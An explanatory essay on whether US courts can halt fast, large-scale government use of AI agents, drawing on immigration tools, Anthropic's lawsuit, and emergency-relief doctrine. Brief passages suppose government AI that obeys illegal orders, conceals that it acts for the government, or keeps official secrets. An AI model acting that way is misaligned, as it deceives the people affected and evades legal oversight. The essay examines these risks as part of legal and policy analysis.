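# Court Challenges to State AI: Speed, Standing, Secrecy and Prior Approval

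## How a court stops a government action, and why AI makes it harder

A person who believes that the US government is breaking the law can ask a federal judge to order it to stop. If waiting for a full trial would do lasting damage, the judge can issue a temporary order first and settle the legality later. Even a temporary order takes time, because somebody has to learn what the government is doing, find a person entitled to sue, gather evidence and file papers, and a judge has to read them. Agencies that work through thousands of employees also need time to act, which gives courts a chance to respond. State AI, meaning an AI system that a government runs or directs to carry out official actions, could remove much of the government's delay without making the courts any faster.

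*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026), by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, uses the term ExecAI for frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) in the US executive branch. They write that fast, coordinated action has obvious uses for a government, but it "might also erode the possibility for courts to intervene" before a lawless action is complete. The people it injured would have to seek a remedy afterwards. Such remedies are harder to get, especially against the federal government, and may be wholly inadequate. The article is a research agenda that presents this as a risk to study, and one of its open questions is how courts can keep emergency relief effective when the government moves faster than they do.

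### State AI now and later

The present-day examples come from immigration enforcement. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already runs systems with many of the problems that the ExecAI article describes. The relevant DHS agencies are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people; Customs and Border Protection (CBP); and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for asylum and other benefits.

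ICE's platform ImmigrationOS combines government records with commercial data and helps officers choose whom to pursue. USCIS uses Asylum Text Analytics to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny and to monitor lawyers and form preparers as a network. ELITE, another ICE system, uses generative AI to extract information from rap sheets and warrants, FedScoop reported in January 2026. ICE also used the Hurricane Score to rate people whose cases were pending outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Mackler criticizes the score for counting how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Closer supervision raised the score, which could then justify even closer supervision. DHS had retired the score by July 2026, after more than seven years, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

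ICE has hired 13 companies for skip tracing, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as finding people through public records, databases, online information and physical surveillance, increasingly with AI. Mackler reports that each company may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, or 650,000 combined. ICE has also bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion social media posts a day, and it plans to have nearly 30 contractors monitor social media for leads. These figures are contract limits and product capacities, and do not show how many people ICE has located or arrested with the help of AI.

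These immigration tools search, rank and flag, and an official makes the decision, at least nominally. In the ExecAI article, O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about future agents that could do any computer-based task as well as a human expert and might obey the president perfectly. A civil servant can refuse an illegal order, and the law protects one who does. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

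In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines an extreme case in which a foreign AI probes the US electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. In about a second, an American military system chooses a counterattack, and by 3:50 it has taken foreign air defences offline. A human officer learns of the operation at 3:51. A court could have no part in such an operation, whatever the rules were.

Ordinary casework may matter more for judges. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein roughly estimated that 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual matters such as a benefits claim or an immigration status. Much of that work is done on computers, and AI agents could do it in bulk on a single instruction. Rozenshtein was thinking of the AI of the next three to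 five years. He said agents at the time could handle fifteen minutes of work or less, and they have since gone well beyond that. Goldsmith doubted that AI could reliably learn what a president wants within that period. Even if he is right, courts would still face a problem, because an agency can use agents to apply a crude and unlawful rule to a hundred thousand files whether or not they can predict what the president wants.

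### From finding out to filing

An emergency lawsuit can start only once somebody learns what the government is doing. Mackler writes that asylum applicants do not learn that the USCIS tool has flagged their files, and that officers need special authorisation to raise an AI-derived finding in an interview. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these have gaps. Records that advocacy groups obtained through freedom-of-information litigation show that ICE operated about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Disclosure has since grown. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 DHS uses in the January 2026 inventory, including 51 at ICE, while MeriTalk counted 209 active ones. More than 50 are labelled "high-impact", the White House budget office's term for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly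 affect rights or safety. FedScoop found that one of these, a translation tool for immigration interviews, had been running for a year before the inventory listed it as in use.

Leaks have often filled such gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues list the Pentagon Papers and the Snowden disclosures among the scandals that came out because an employee spoke up, and they do not expect AI systems built to guard government secrets to do the same. They add that an AI system acting online might not reveal that it belongs to the government, which would leave its victims unsure whom to sue.

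Next, the case needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who can show a concrete, personal injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone who merely disapproves of a programme lacks standing, and someone who only suspects that an AI system has singled them out may struggle to prove it.

The plaintiff also needs a rule that the government has broken and a law that allows a court to hear the claim. The states that challenged President Trump's 2025 order on birthright citizenship relied on the Constitution. Other plaintiffs rely on statutes, and Congress can narrow what a court may do under them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009) quotes an immigration statute that bars every court except the Supreme Court from blocking the operation of certain enforcement provisions, other than for an individual already in proceedings. Where that limit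 applies, lower courts can halt a programme only person by person, even if the government runs it across a whole population.

Once the lawyers have a plaintiff and a legal ground, they file a complaint in a federal district court, which is a trial court. They attach a request for emergency relief and sworn statements about the harm.

### Temporary orders

If the harm is only days away, the plaintiff asks for a temporary restraining order, which a judge issues within hours or days to keep things as they are until a hearing. According to *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025), the order lasts no more than 14 days unless both sides agree to a longer period or the judge finds good cause, and the judge must state specific facts that show an irreparable injury. A judge can grant the order ex parte, after hearing from the plaintiff alone. In that case, Rule 65 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*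 requires the court to hold the next hearing at the earliest possible time, and the government can ask the judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice. The rule also requires the plaintiff to post security, money that covers the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

The birthright citizenship litigation shows how quickly the ordinary process can work. Washington and other states got a restraining order two days after asking a federal court for one, and a preliminary injunction two weeks later. But the president had signed the citizenship order publicly, and it had not yet taken effect, so the states had time to count the children it would affect (more than 1,100 births a month in their territory, by their own figures). If an agency gave an AI system an unannounced instruction, its opponents would have neither the notice nor the time to prepare.

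A preliminary injunction is the longer-lasting order. It forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case, and a judge can grant it only after the other side has had a chance to argue against it. The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). A plaintiff must show that:

1. she is likely to win the case in the end, or, as lawyers put it, "on the merits";
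2. she is likely to suffer irreparable harm if the court does not act now, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot make good;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides tips in her favour;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups had won an order requiring the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship during training off southern California. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required a likelihood. It then ruled for the Navy without deciding who would probably win on the law, because the need to train crews against submarines plainly outweighed the groups' interest in the animals. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have let a strong legal case make up for less certain harm.

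Under *Winter*, a plaintiff challenging State AI has to show what a system will probably do to her, perhaps before she knows how it works, and she can lose even with a good legal claim if the government invokes military need. *Winter* was unusual because the Court did not decide it on the likelihood of winning. In disputes over presidential action, that likelihood tends to count most, according to Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0*, a primer from February 2025. Judges are reluctant to block a probably lawful policy for years or let a probably unlawful one continue, but they have to predict which it is early, with incomplete facts and brief legal argument.

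The state-secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. If a judge accepts the government's claim of privilege, the plaintiff has to continue without that evidence, and some cases end as a result.

A successful plaintiff's court order may also protect few other people. District judges used to issue universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA*, which grew out of the birthright citizenship cases, that such orders probably exceed the power Congress has given the courts. An injunction may still be broad enough to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and a class action can bring many people into one case.

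### Stays, appeals and compliance

The government can answer an injunction by asking for a stay, which temporarily suspends a lower court's order. An injunction, by contrast, directs a person's conduct, as the Supreme Court explained in *Nken*. Judges consider whether the party requesting the stay has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without the stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. When the government opposes the stay, the last two merge because harm to the government and harm to the public are treated as the same.

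Individuals can ask for stays as well. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, asked to halt his deportation while a court reviewed his case, and the Supreme Court agreed that he had to meet only the four-part test, not a much stricter statutory one. It also held that deportation is not irreparable in itself, because a person who later wins can return and regain their former status. A government lawyer could use the same reasoning to argue that a mass of wrong decisions by State AI may not count as irreparable if officials can formally undo them later, even if the months in between are hard for the people affected.

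Appeals judges who need time to consider a stay can issue an administrative stay, a brief freeze that involves little or no study of the merits. Executive Functions notes that some courts have let these freezes run for a very long time. They can also work against the government. In October 2022 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit halted President Biden's cancellation of student loans by granting an emergency motion for an administrative stay in *Nebraska v. Biden* (cited in Pleters, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, observes that the Supreme Court rarely gives its reasons in emergency cases, although Justice Gorsuch restated the *Nken* test in a 2024 opinion.

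Either side can immediately appeal a preliminary injunction, but usually not a restraining order. Pleters writes that the appeals court may reverse only for "abuse of discretion", so the trial judge's first reading of the facts influences the appeal. A final ruling on whether the policy was legal usually takes years.

Even after a court issues an order, officials still have to obey it. Tech Policy Press (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that ICE had probably violated more court orders in January 2026 than certain agencies had in their history. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make ExecAI carry out court orders automatically. That would help only if the people in charge of the system wanted it or Congress required it.

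### Why money afterwards is often unavailable

When an order comes too late, the injured person is left to seek money, and the federal government is hard to sue for money. It has sovereign immunity, meaning nobody can sue it without its consent. Until 1946 that generally kept people from recovering anything for injuries that government employees caused, according to Advocate Magazine's *Suing federal agencies such as ICE/DHS utilizing the Federal Tort Claims Act*. Congress then gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act. But plaintiffs under the Act must allege an ordinary civil wrong such as negligence or assault, not a breach of the Constitution, and they can win only money, not an order to stop, according to Institute for Justice's *Barriers to Holding Federal Agents Accountable*. The Act also excludes claims over officials' discretionary choices, which might well include the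 choice to adopt a particular AI system. Suing the official personally is no easier. Congress lets people sue state and local officials for constitutional violations but has passed no equivalent for federal ones, as The Marshall Project (2026) explains. People can try a *Bivens* claim, a remedy the Supreme Court created in 1971, but the Court has since cut it back so far that Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* (2026) describes it as essentially blocked. Harrison Stark of the University of Wisconsin Law School told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that winning damages from federal officials is arguably harder now than at any time in American history. If an AI agent did the act, there may be no individual officer who did it.

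### Four views and four questions

One response is to rely on existing emergency procedures, on the view that judges can move quickly when they must. Another is to keep courts within their ordinary limits on who may sue and what a judge may order, even if some unlawful actions get through, because a faster executive does not give judges new powers. A more demanding proposal is pre-clearance, which bars the government from acting until a court or other independent body has approved. Since no judge could read thousands of files in a few minutes, this might have to be programme approval, which covers a whole category of actions and its rules. The last response is to build the safeguard into the software with law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them.

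The disagreement turns on four questions:

- Can a court act before the harm is done?
- Who can sue before the harm happens?
- How far can the government keep the facts from the court?
- Does prior approval restrain the government in practice?

People who think that judges can act within hours, and that most wrong decisions are reversible, will see little need for prior approval. Faster restraining orders will not reassure people who expect secrecy to keep victims from ever learning what happened to them. If the bodies that grant approval almost never refuse it, prior approval causes delay and protects few people, so protection depends much more on how engineers design the AI.

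## The view that existing emergency procedures are enough

The argument for relying on existing procedures is that a court can stop AI decisions without reviewing each one. No judge could review a hundred thousand decisions while an agency was sending them out. But a person wrote the instruction the software carries out, a person signed the contract for it, and an official usually approved the rule it applies. A plaintiff can challenge any of these, and a single order against one can stop every decision that depends on it.

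Few people who write about State AI openly hold this view, and the case for it rests mostly on what judges have done in other emergencies. Justice Kavanaugh came close to it in his concurrence in *Trump v. CASA*, though he was writing about presidential policies in general. He thought that plaintiffs still had ways to win broad temporary relief, and that the Supreme Court would keep deciding whether major new policies could take effect while lawsuits continued.

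### Suing over the instruction

Suppose a benefits agency tells its AI agents to cut off everyone whose details differ between two databases, and the law requires a hearing first. A recipient about to lose her payments can challenge the missing hearing without knowing how the model treated her file or anyone else's. If she wins, the judge orders the agency to stop applying the instruction. Under Rule 65 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, an injunction binds the agency's officers, employees and agents, and anyone working with them who has actual notice of it, so a contractor running the software would have to stop too.

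AI might make such a suit easier. When thousands of officials use their own judgement, government lawyers can say that there is no single policy to challenge. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a private employer and refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as one class, because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. An agency that gives one instruction to many copies of one model would find that harder to argue, unless the instruction was as loose as "use your judgement". Officials could also comply with a ruling faster, because they can switch off software more quickly than they can retrain a workforce.

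### Steel mills, deportations and a blacklisted AI company

On the evening of 8 April 1952, President Truman announced in a broadcast that the government was taking over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was due to begin at midnight, and he feared it would cut off supplies for the Korean War. About half an hour after the broadcast ended, the companies' lawyers were at a federal judge's home. The judge set a hearing for 11:30 the next morning. Another judge heard the case and refused a temporary restraining order, partly because he thought the companies could recover their losses later.

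A third judge, David Pine, granted the companies a preliminary injunction on 30 April, but the appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, on 3 May, heard it on 12 May and ruled for the companies on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure began.

Judge Pine's injunction blocked the standing instruction. It barred the Secretary of Commerce from "acting under the purported authority of Executive Order No. 10340", so the companies did not have to challenge each command given at each mill. Truman returned the mills as soon as he lost, but they were easy to return because the companies' own managers had kept running them. Eight weeks of nominal government control did far less damage than eight weeks without income would do to a family on benefits.

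The Supreme Court moved much faster in April 2025. President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. On 17 April a federal judge in Texas refused to protect two detainees, and officials then began handing out deportation notices. The detainees' lawyers filed a new emergency request at 12:34 a.m. Texas time on 18 April. After 14 hours and 28 minutes without a ruling, they appealed, and they applied to the Supreme Court the same day. Shortly after midnight in Washington, about a day after the emergency request, the Court ordered the government not to remove the detainees.

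Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, complained in his dissent in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025) that the U.S. Supreme Court had "hastily and prematurely granted unprecedented emergency relief". On 16 May, the Court explained in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) that it had understood the government to claim a right to start removals at midnight Texas time. It treated the trial judge's silence as a refusal that the detainees could appeal, and held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was too little. The vote was 7–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*. The Court kept the pause in place and told lower courts to handle such cases "expeditiously", a word the law professor Steve Vladeck highlights in *151. The Supreme Court's (Alien Enemies Act) Patience is Wearing Thin*.

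The overnight order protected a putative class, meaning a group that lawyers have asked to represent but that no court has yet approved. Judges can therefore protect people who have not sued, even before a court approves the class. This is probably the best precedent for stopping a fast government programme, but it depended on the notices, without which the lawyers would not have known that they had only hours. The government was giving out the notices because the Supreme Court had required them eleven days earlier, after a judge's order failed to turn back deportation flights in March.

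In the most recent of the three cases, the AI company Anthropic challenged a government sanction. The company had refused to let the Department of War (the Pentagon) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic and ordered his department to designate it a "supply chain risk". The courts did not review anything a State AI had done, so the case is useful mainly as evidence of how quickly judges handle an urgent national-security dispute.

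Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin held a 21-minute conference the next afternoon and set a hearing for two weeks later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 26 March, 17 days after the filing, she granted a preliminary injunction. She thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for its speech and denied it due process. Her order covered the president's instruction, Hegseth's instruction and the designation, and it applied to more than 30 agencies and officials. It did not require the Department of War to use Claude, according to a law firm's note published by Chambers. She delayed the order by seven days so that the government could ask the appeals court for a stay.

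The judge issued her final ruling on 27 August. She opened the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by describing the government's measures and then calling the record supporting them "slim." She set the designation aside and refused the government another seven-day pause.

Anthropic was less successful in Washington. The department had made a second designation under a different statute, and Congress sends challenges under that statute to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there on 9 March too and asked for a stay two days later, which the judges refused on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their reasons. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because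 it could not recover lost business even if it won. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was legal.

The D.C. judges agreed to expedite the case instead. They heard argument on 19 May, asked for two further rounds of briefs, and ruled on 25 September, 200 days after the filing. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority upheld the designation. Judge Henderson dissented. At the argument she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

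Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The government's appeal from the California injunction was also unresolved in October. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands under one statute, but Judge Lin has struck down the wider bans and the designation under the other statute.

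I would not treat the 17 days in California as typical. Anthropic had prominent lawyers and enough money to fight in two courts at once, and the president had used social media to announce the ban. The D.C. Circuit took a month to rule on emergency relief, then refused it. If a State AI were doing military work, its critics would probably find courts just as reluctant to interfere.

### Protecting people who have not sued

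A single order that stops many acts has to cover many people. *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, made such orders harder to get. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, reasoned that in 1789 Congress gave federal courts roughly the powers of the English Court of Chancery, which had nothing like a universal injunction. People who have not sued may benefit only as a side effect of the plaintiffs' relief. Her example was a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The court can help the person who sued only by ordering the music off, which also helps the other neighbours.

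An injunction against an AI system can often protect the plaintiff alone, unlike an order to turn down loud music, which helps every neighbor. An agency could comply with a narrow injunction by adding the plaintiff's name to a list of files that its AI agents must skip, and continue with everyone else. A human bureaucracy might find it easier to suspend a policy than to track exceptions, but an AI system can track them with almost no extra effort. Plaintiffs would have a better argument for a broad order if the agency could not separate their cases from everyone else's, for example because it had trained a model on records that it had no right to use.

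Class actions partly fill the gap. Rule 23 allows a class to seek an injunction when the government has acted on grounds that apply to the whole group, which fits an instruction to an AI system fairly well. Within hours of the *CASA* decision, lawyers filed a class action in New Hampshire on behalf of children the birthright citizenship order would affect. On 10 July, thirteen days later, Judge Joseph Laplante provisionally approved a nationwide class and blocked the order for its members.

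Justice Alito warned in *CASA* that if judges approved classes too easily, the universal injunction would "return from the grave under the guise of 'nationwide class relief'". To get a class approved, lawyers must show that its members share a legal question and that the named plaintiffs can represent them, and the government can contest both. In immigration cases, the statute quoted in *Nken v. Holder* bars class-wide injunctions against some enforcement provisions.

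The other substitute comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. It requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action and lets them postpone an action's effect while a case is pending. Many judges read this as a power to cancel a rule for everyone, much as an appeals court cancels a judgment. The majority in *CASA* expressly left that question open. Judge Lin used the power in August to set aside the designation of Anthropic and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out the president's instruction. She had to act against the agencies because the Act does not treat the president as one. A plaintiff in a State AI case would likewise challenge the agency that put the president's wishes into its software.

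### Choosing a target

If challengers sue over the whole programme, a court may decide there is nothing definite enough to review. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), environmentalists challenged what they called the government's "land withdrawal review program". The Supreme Court said that the name covered many separate decisions about land, and that anyone seeking to improve a whole programme should go to the agency or Congress. To sue, the plaintiffs had to challenge a particular final action that harmed them.

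Judges still disagree about where that line is. In 2025 a union and other plaintiffs argued that the Trump administration was carrying out a plan to shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the mass firings. A D.C. Circuit panel dissolved her injunction, partly because it saw no final agency action to review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2025). In December the full court threw out the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case, keeping the injunction in force until then, subject to a partial stay (Orrick, *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction*, 2025). An undocumented instruction to an AI system could lead to the same argument. An agency that wrote down its instruction and formally approved it would be easier to sue than one that kept adjusting a prompt.

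A plaintiff can also fail to get emergency relief by challenging a general order rather than the specific actions taken under it. President Trump ordered agencies in February 2025 to prepare for large layoffs, and a district judge blocked the plans across the government. The Supreme Court suspended that injunction on 8 July, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*. It thought the order was probably lawful and took no position on any agency's actual layoff plan. This seems to me a serious problem for the argument about standing instructions. "Use AI to find people who are not entitled to benefits" is a lawful instruction. The illegality may appear only in how the AI agents carry it out, and by then they may have worked through most of the files.

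Courts can sometimes order the government to undo its actions. After an executive order of 14 March 2025 led to the dismantling of Voice of America and related broadcasters, five lawsuits came before Judge Royce Lamberth. In April he ordered the government to return employees and contractors to their previous status, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An appeals panel paused that part of his order in early May.

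Such pauses are common. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* lists four cases in which the Supreme Court granted the administration's requests between 19 May and 6 June alone, 16 to 43 days after the administration filed them. A broad order against a State AI programme would be an obvious candidate for such a pause. If a higher court paused the order, the agents could finish their work during the appeal.

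The plaintiff would still need standing to challenge the programme, which was also an issue when preservationists sued over the White House ballroom.

### Are courts too slow for AI?

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that judges have not settled the main legal questions about AI early enough for the answers to have the influence on the industry that they could have had. He cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the docket had more than 1,300 entries, but the trial court was not close to resolving the case.

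Meanwhile the companies kept growing. By his figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion to nearly $20 billion in nine months. He argues that this delay changes the outcome, because once a large part of the economy depends on training models on copyrighted text, a judge will be very reluctant to call it illegal, whatever the better reading of the law was at the start.

Nearly all of these examples are suits against private companies, which limits what they show about suits against the government. A newspaper that wins after five years can collect damages, so a court has less reason to hurry, but someone harmed by the federal government often can't collect them. Copyright cases also involve years of fighting over evidence, including millions of users' chatbot conversations, whereas judges mostly decide challenges to agency action on the documents the agency had when it acted.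 Judge Lin reached final judgment 171 days after the complaint. Wilf-Townsend calls her injunction "a fast form of relief" and accepts that judges "have tools to speed things up". He wants them to give more weight to a quick decision and less to gathering further facts.

His point about dependence does apply to the government. If an agency has moved its casework to AI agents and let its caseworkers go, a judge who finds the system unlawful two years later may have to choose between tolerating it and interrupting payments to millions of people. The disruption would count in the agency's favour when the judge weighed the public interest. The first few weeks of a case therefore matter more than they would if the agency could easily return to its old methods.

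Wilf-Townsend also thinks Anthropic would have suffered "a sustained wound" if the court had refused an injunction and the case had gone ahead at the usual pace. The D.C. Circuit had refused a stay five weeks before he published. The company waited until late September for that court's ruling, which went against it.

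## The view that courts should keep to their ordinary limits

When the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic emergency relief, its judges were reluctant to manage military purchases during a conflict. Advocates of judicial restraint are similarly reluctant to have courts manage the executive's work in general. They want courts to stop illegal acts, but only when someone with a real stake sues, and only for the parties to that case. They think judges should keep to this role even when the government acts faster.

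### Deciding cases without supervising the executive

The law professor Samuel Bray has argued for this position through four administrations, and the Supreme Court cited him in *Trump v. CASA*. He writes about universal injunctions, so applying his argument to State AI extends it beyond his subject.

Bray (2025), in *Statement of Professor Samuel L. Bray*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that each branch of government works in its own way. Congress passes general laws but cannot decide particular cases. The executive enforces the laws but cannot choose which ones to keep. Courts can bind a president, yet "they cannot even lift a finger unless a litigant brings a case". A judge who has decided the case and given the parties a remedy has no authority to settle other people's disputes.

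Suppose a judge learns from one benefits case that AI agents are mishandling thousands of other files. In Bray's view, the judge can protect the plaintiff but not take charge of the agency's software. The other recipients would need a class action, their own lawsuits or a precedent from an appeals court. Bray prefers class actions to universal injunctions partly because all members of a class win or lose together. With universal injunctions, the government could win 99 cases out of 100 and still have to stop the policy everywhere because of the one it lost.

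Bray also thinks courts would lose authority if they did more. Judges cannot enforce their own orders. They rely on public acceptance and on the executive not flagrantly resisting, he said in Battle of the Branches' 2025 podcast *Universal Injunctions and the Politics of Restraint*. People obey judgments "even in the bitterest disputes", he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's 'lightning speed' outpaces the courts* (2026), and he thinks this power depends on judges accepting the limits that come with it.

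Under this view, officials must still obey the law. In written answers to senators, Bray said that officials must follow court orders even when they object on moral grounds, and that the judges who issued universal injunctions had acted in good faith. He also accepts that courts may move quickly to preserve a settled practice. On the podcast he predicted that judges would find other ways to block the birthright citizenship order, because all three branches had followed the existing rule for a century. By the same reasoning, a judge could act quickly to preserve a long-established right to a hearing before an AI agent cuts off someone's benefits, but would have less reason to hurry if the plaintiff wanted safeguards that no law had required before.

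His other main argument is that in a democracy elected officials may do what they want within constitutional limits, "whether it's good or bad", and he told the Senate that judges should not block nearly everything they try. His examples included President Obama's overtime rules, President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's first travel ban. A president who had campaigned on replacing caseworkers with software could likewise say that voters had chosen this and could later reverse it. That is a good reason for judges to tolerate an unwise AI programme but not an illegal one, because a president who wins an election is still bound by existing statutes.

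### Military judgement in *Winter*

The claim that judges know less than the executive about security has strong support in *Winter v. NRDC*, the 2008 case on naval sonar. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the Navy was objecting to two of the six conditions a trial judge had imposed. One was a 2,200-yard shutdown zone, with more than a hundred times the area of the Navy's own 200-yard zone. The other required the Navy to reduce sonar power when differences in water temperature carried sound unusually far, although submarine crews learn to hide in those conditions.

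The appeals court had dismissed the Navy's fears as speculative because the Navy had never trained under such rules. Chief Justice Roberts replied that defendants almost always lack such experience when a plaintiff wants to change what they do. He accepted the sworn predictions of senior officers, and quoted an earlier opinion's remark that most judges do not "begin the day with briefings" about new threats. He added that the Navy did not have to wait until it was unable to train enough sailors before asking a court to lift the limits, because "by then it may be too late."

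The Court gave less weight to the environmental groups' predictions. The appeals court had read the Navy's own figures as implying 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. Roberts described the most serious possible injury as harm to "an unknown number" of animals. If judges treated a military AI system in the same way, they could give an officer's forecast of the harm a pause would do more weight than the plaintiff's evidence of harm.

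*Winter* helps the government less when the technology is new. Roberts said that military interests do not always prevail. He also noted that the Navy had trained off southern California for 40 years and had prepared a 293-page environmental assessment, so the case did not involve a new activity "with completely unknown effects on the environment". An AI agent that the military deployed last month has no such record. In addition, the groups claimed only that the Navy owed the public a fuller study, which a judge could order without interrupting the training. A study would not fix the problem if an AI system's action is itself illegal.

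The plaintiffs in *Winter* were groups that wanted to watch, study and photograph whales, and they did not risk losing their freedom or the money they needed to live on. In the Anthropic order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, the court weighed a company's revenue. Neither decision settles how heavily a court should weigh an officer's forecast against a person's detention.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether judges should still defer to the executive if AI gives them comparable expertise. Good AI tools might well help a judge follow a dispute about sonar or a model's error rate, but they would not give her access to that morning's threat briefing, because the executive controls who sees it.

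### The cost of a mistaken stop

A judge who wrongly refuses to act harms the plaintiff, but one who wrongly stops a government programme may harm people who were never in court. The litigation over the 2010 Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium shows how hard it can be to tell which mistake a judge is making.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. On 28 May the Interior Department ordered a six-month moratorium on new deepwater drilling and on work at 33 wells already in progress. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels, sued on 7 June with other companies. On 22 June, 15 days later and with oil still pouring into the Gulf, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010).

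Feldman had good reasons to distrust the department. It reported that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but five of them, and three other advisers, publicly rejected the blanket halt. The draft they had seen covered exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and officials later lowered the threshold to 500 feet without properly explaining why. The officials also had not considered suspending only the rigs that failed to meet new safety rules. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. He thought that an invalid decision could not justify the loss of jobs, contracts and domestic energy.

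But a badly explained precaution may still be wise. The department had suggested that the spill had stretched its resources too thin to cope with another blowout. If drilling had resumed and a second well had failed, a later ruling in the government's favour would have been of little use.

On 12 July, 20 days after the injunction, Interior replaced the moratorium with one that was identical "in scope and substance" but had a longer explanation. It cited 618 new documents totaling more than 6,000 pages, although Feldman noted that almost everything in the new order had been available to officials before the first one. The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October. Feldman held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs.

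An appeals court reversed that ruling. Judge Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, explained that Feldman had blocked the first moratorium because the department had failed to justify it, but that he had not forbidden the department to issue another. Southwick called the companies' victory "fleeting". Judge Elrod, dissenting, warned that courts would become "toothless" if they did not insist on compliance.

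A defender of restraint could say the courts did their job by making the department give better reasons and leaving the policy to officials. With State AI, that might protect people for only a few hours. An agency that lost because of a poor explanation could have AI agents write a longer one overnight and restart the programme in the morning. To prevent this, a judge would have to rule that the agency had no power to run the programme at all, or write an injunction that also covered close substitutes. Southwick thought such an injunction would have made the contempt finding easier to defend.

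### Systems that cannot wait

A mistaken stop could do much more harm when the AI is defensive. In the lecture where he imagined an attack on the electrical grid, Rozenshtein also described automated tools that the federal cybersecurity agency already uses, which block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. A restraining order that switched them off for 14 days could let through about 38 million of those requests. Many might be harmless, but human analysts could not sort them in time, and an attacker who read about the order would know when to strike. The government could ask the judge to reconsider, but an attack could be over before its lawyers had drafted the motion.

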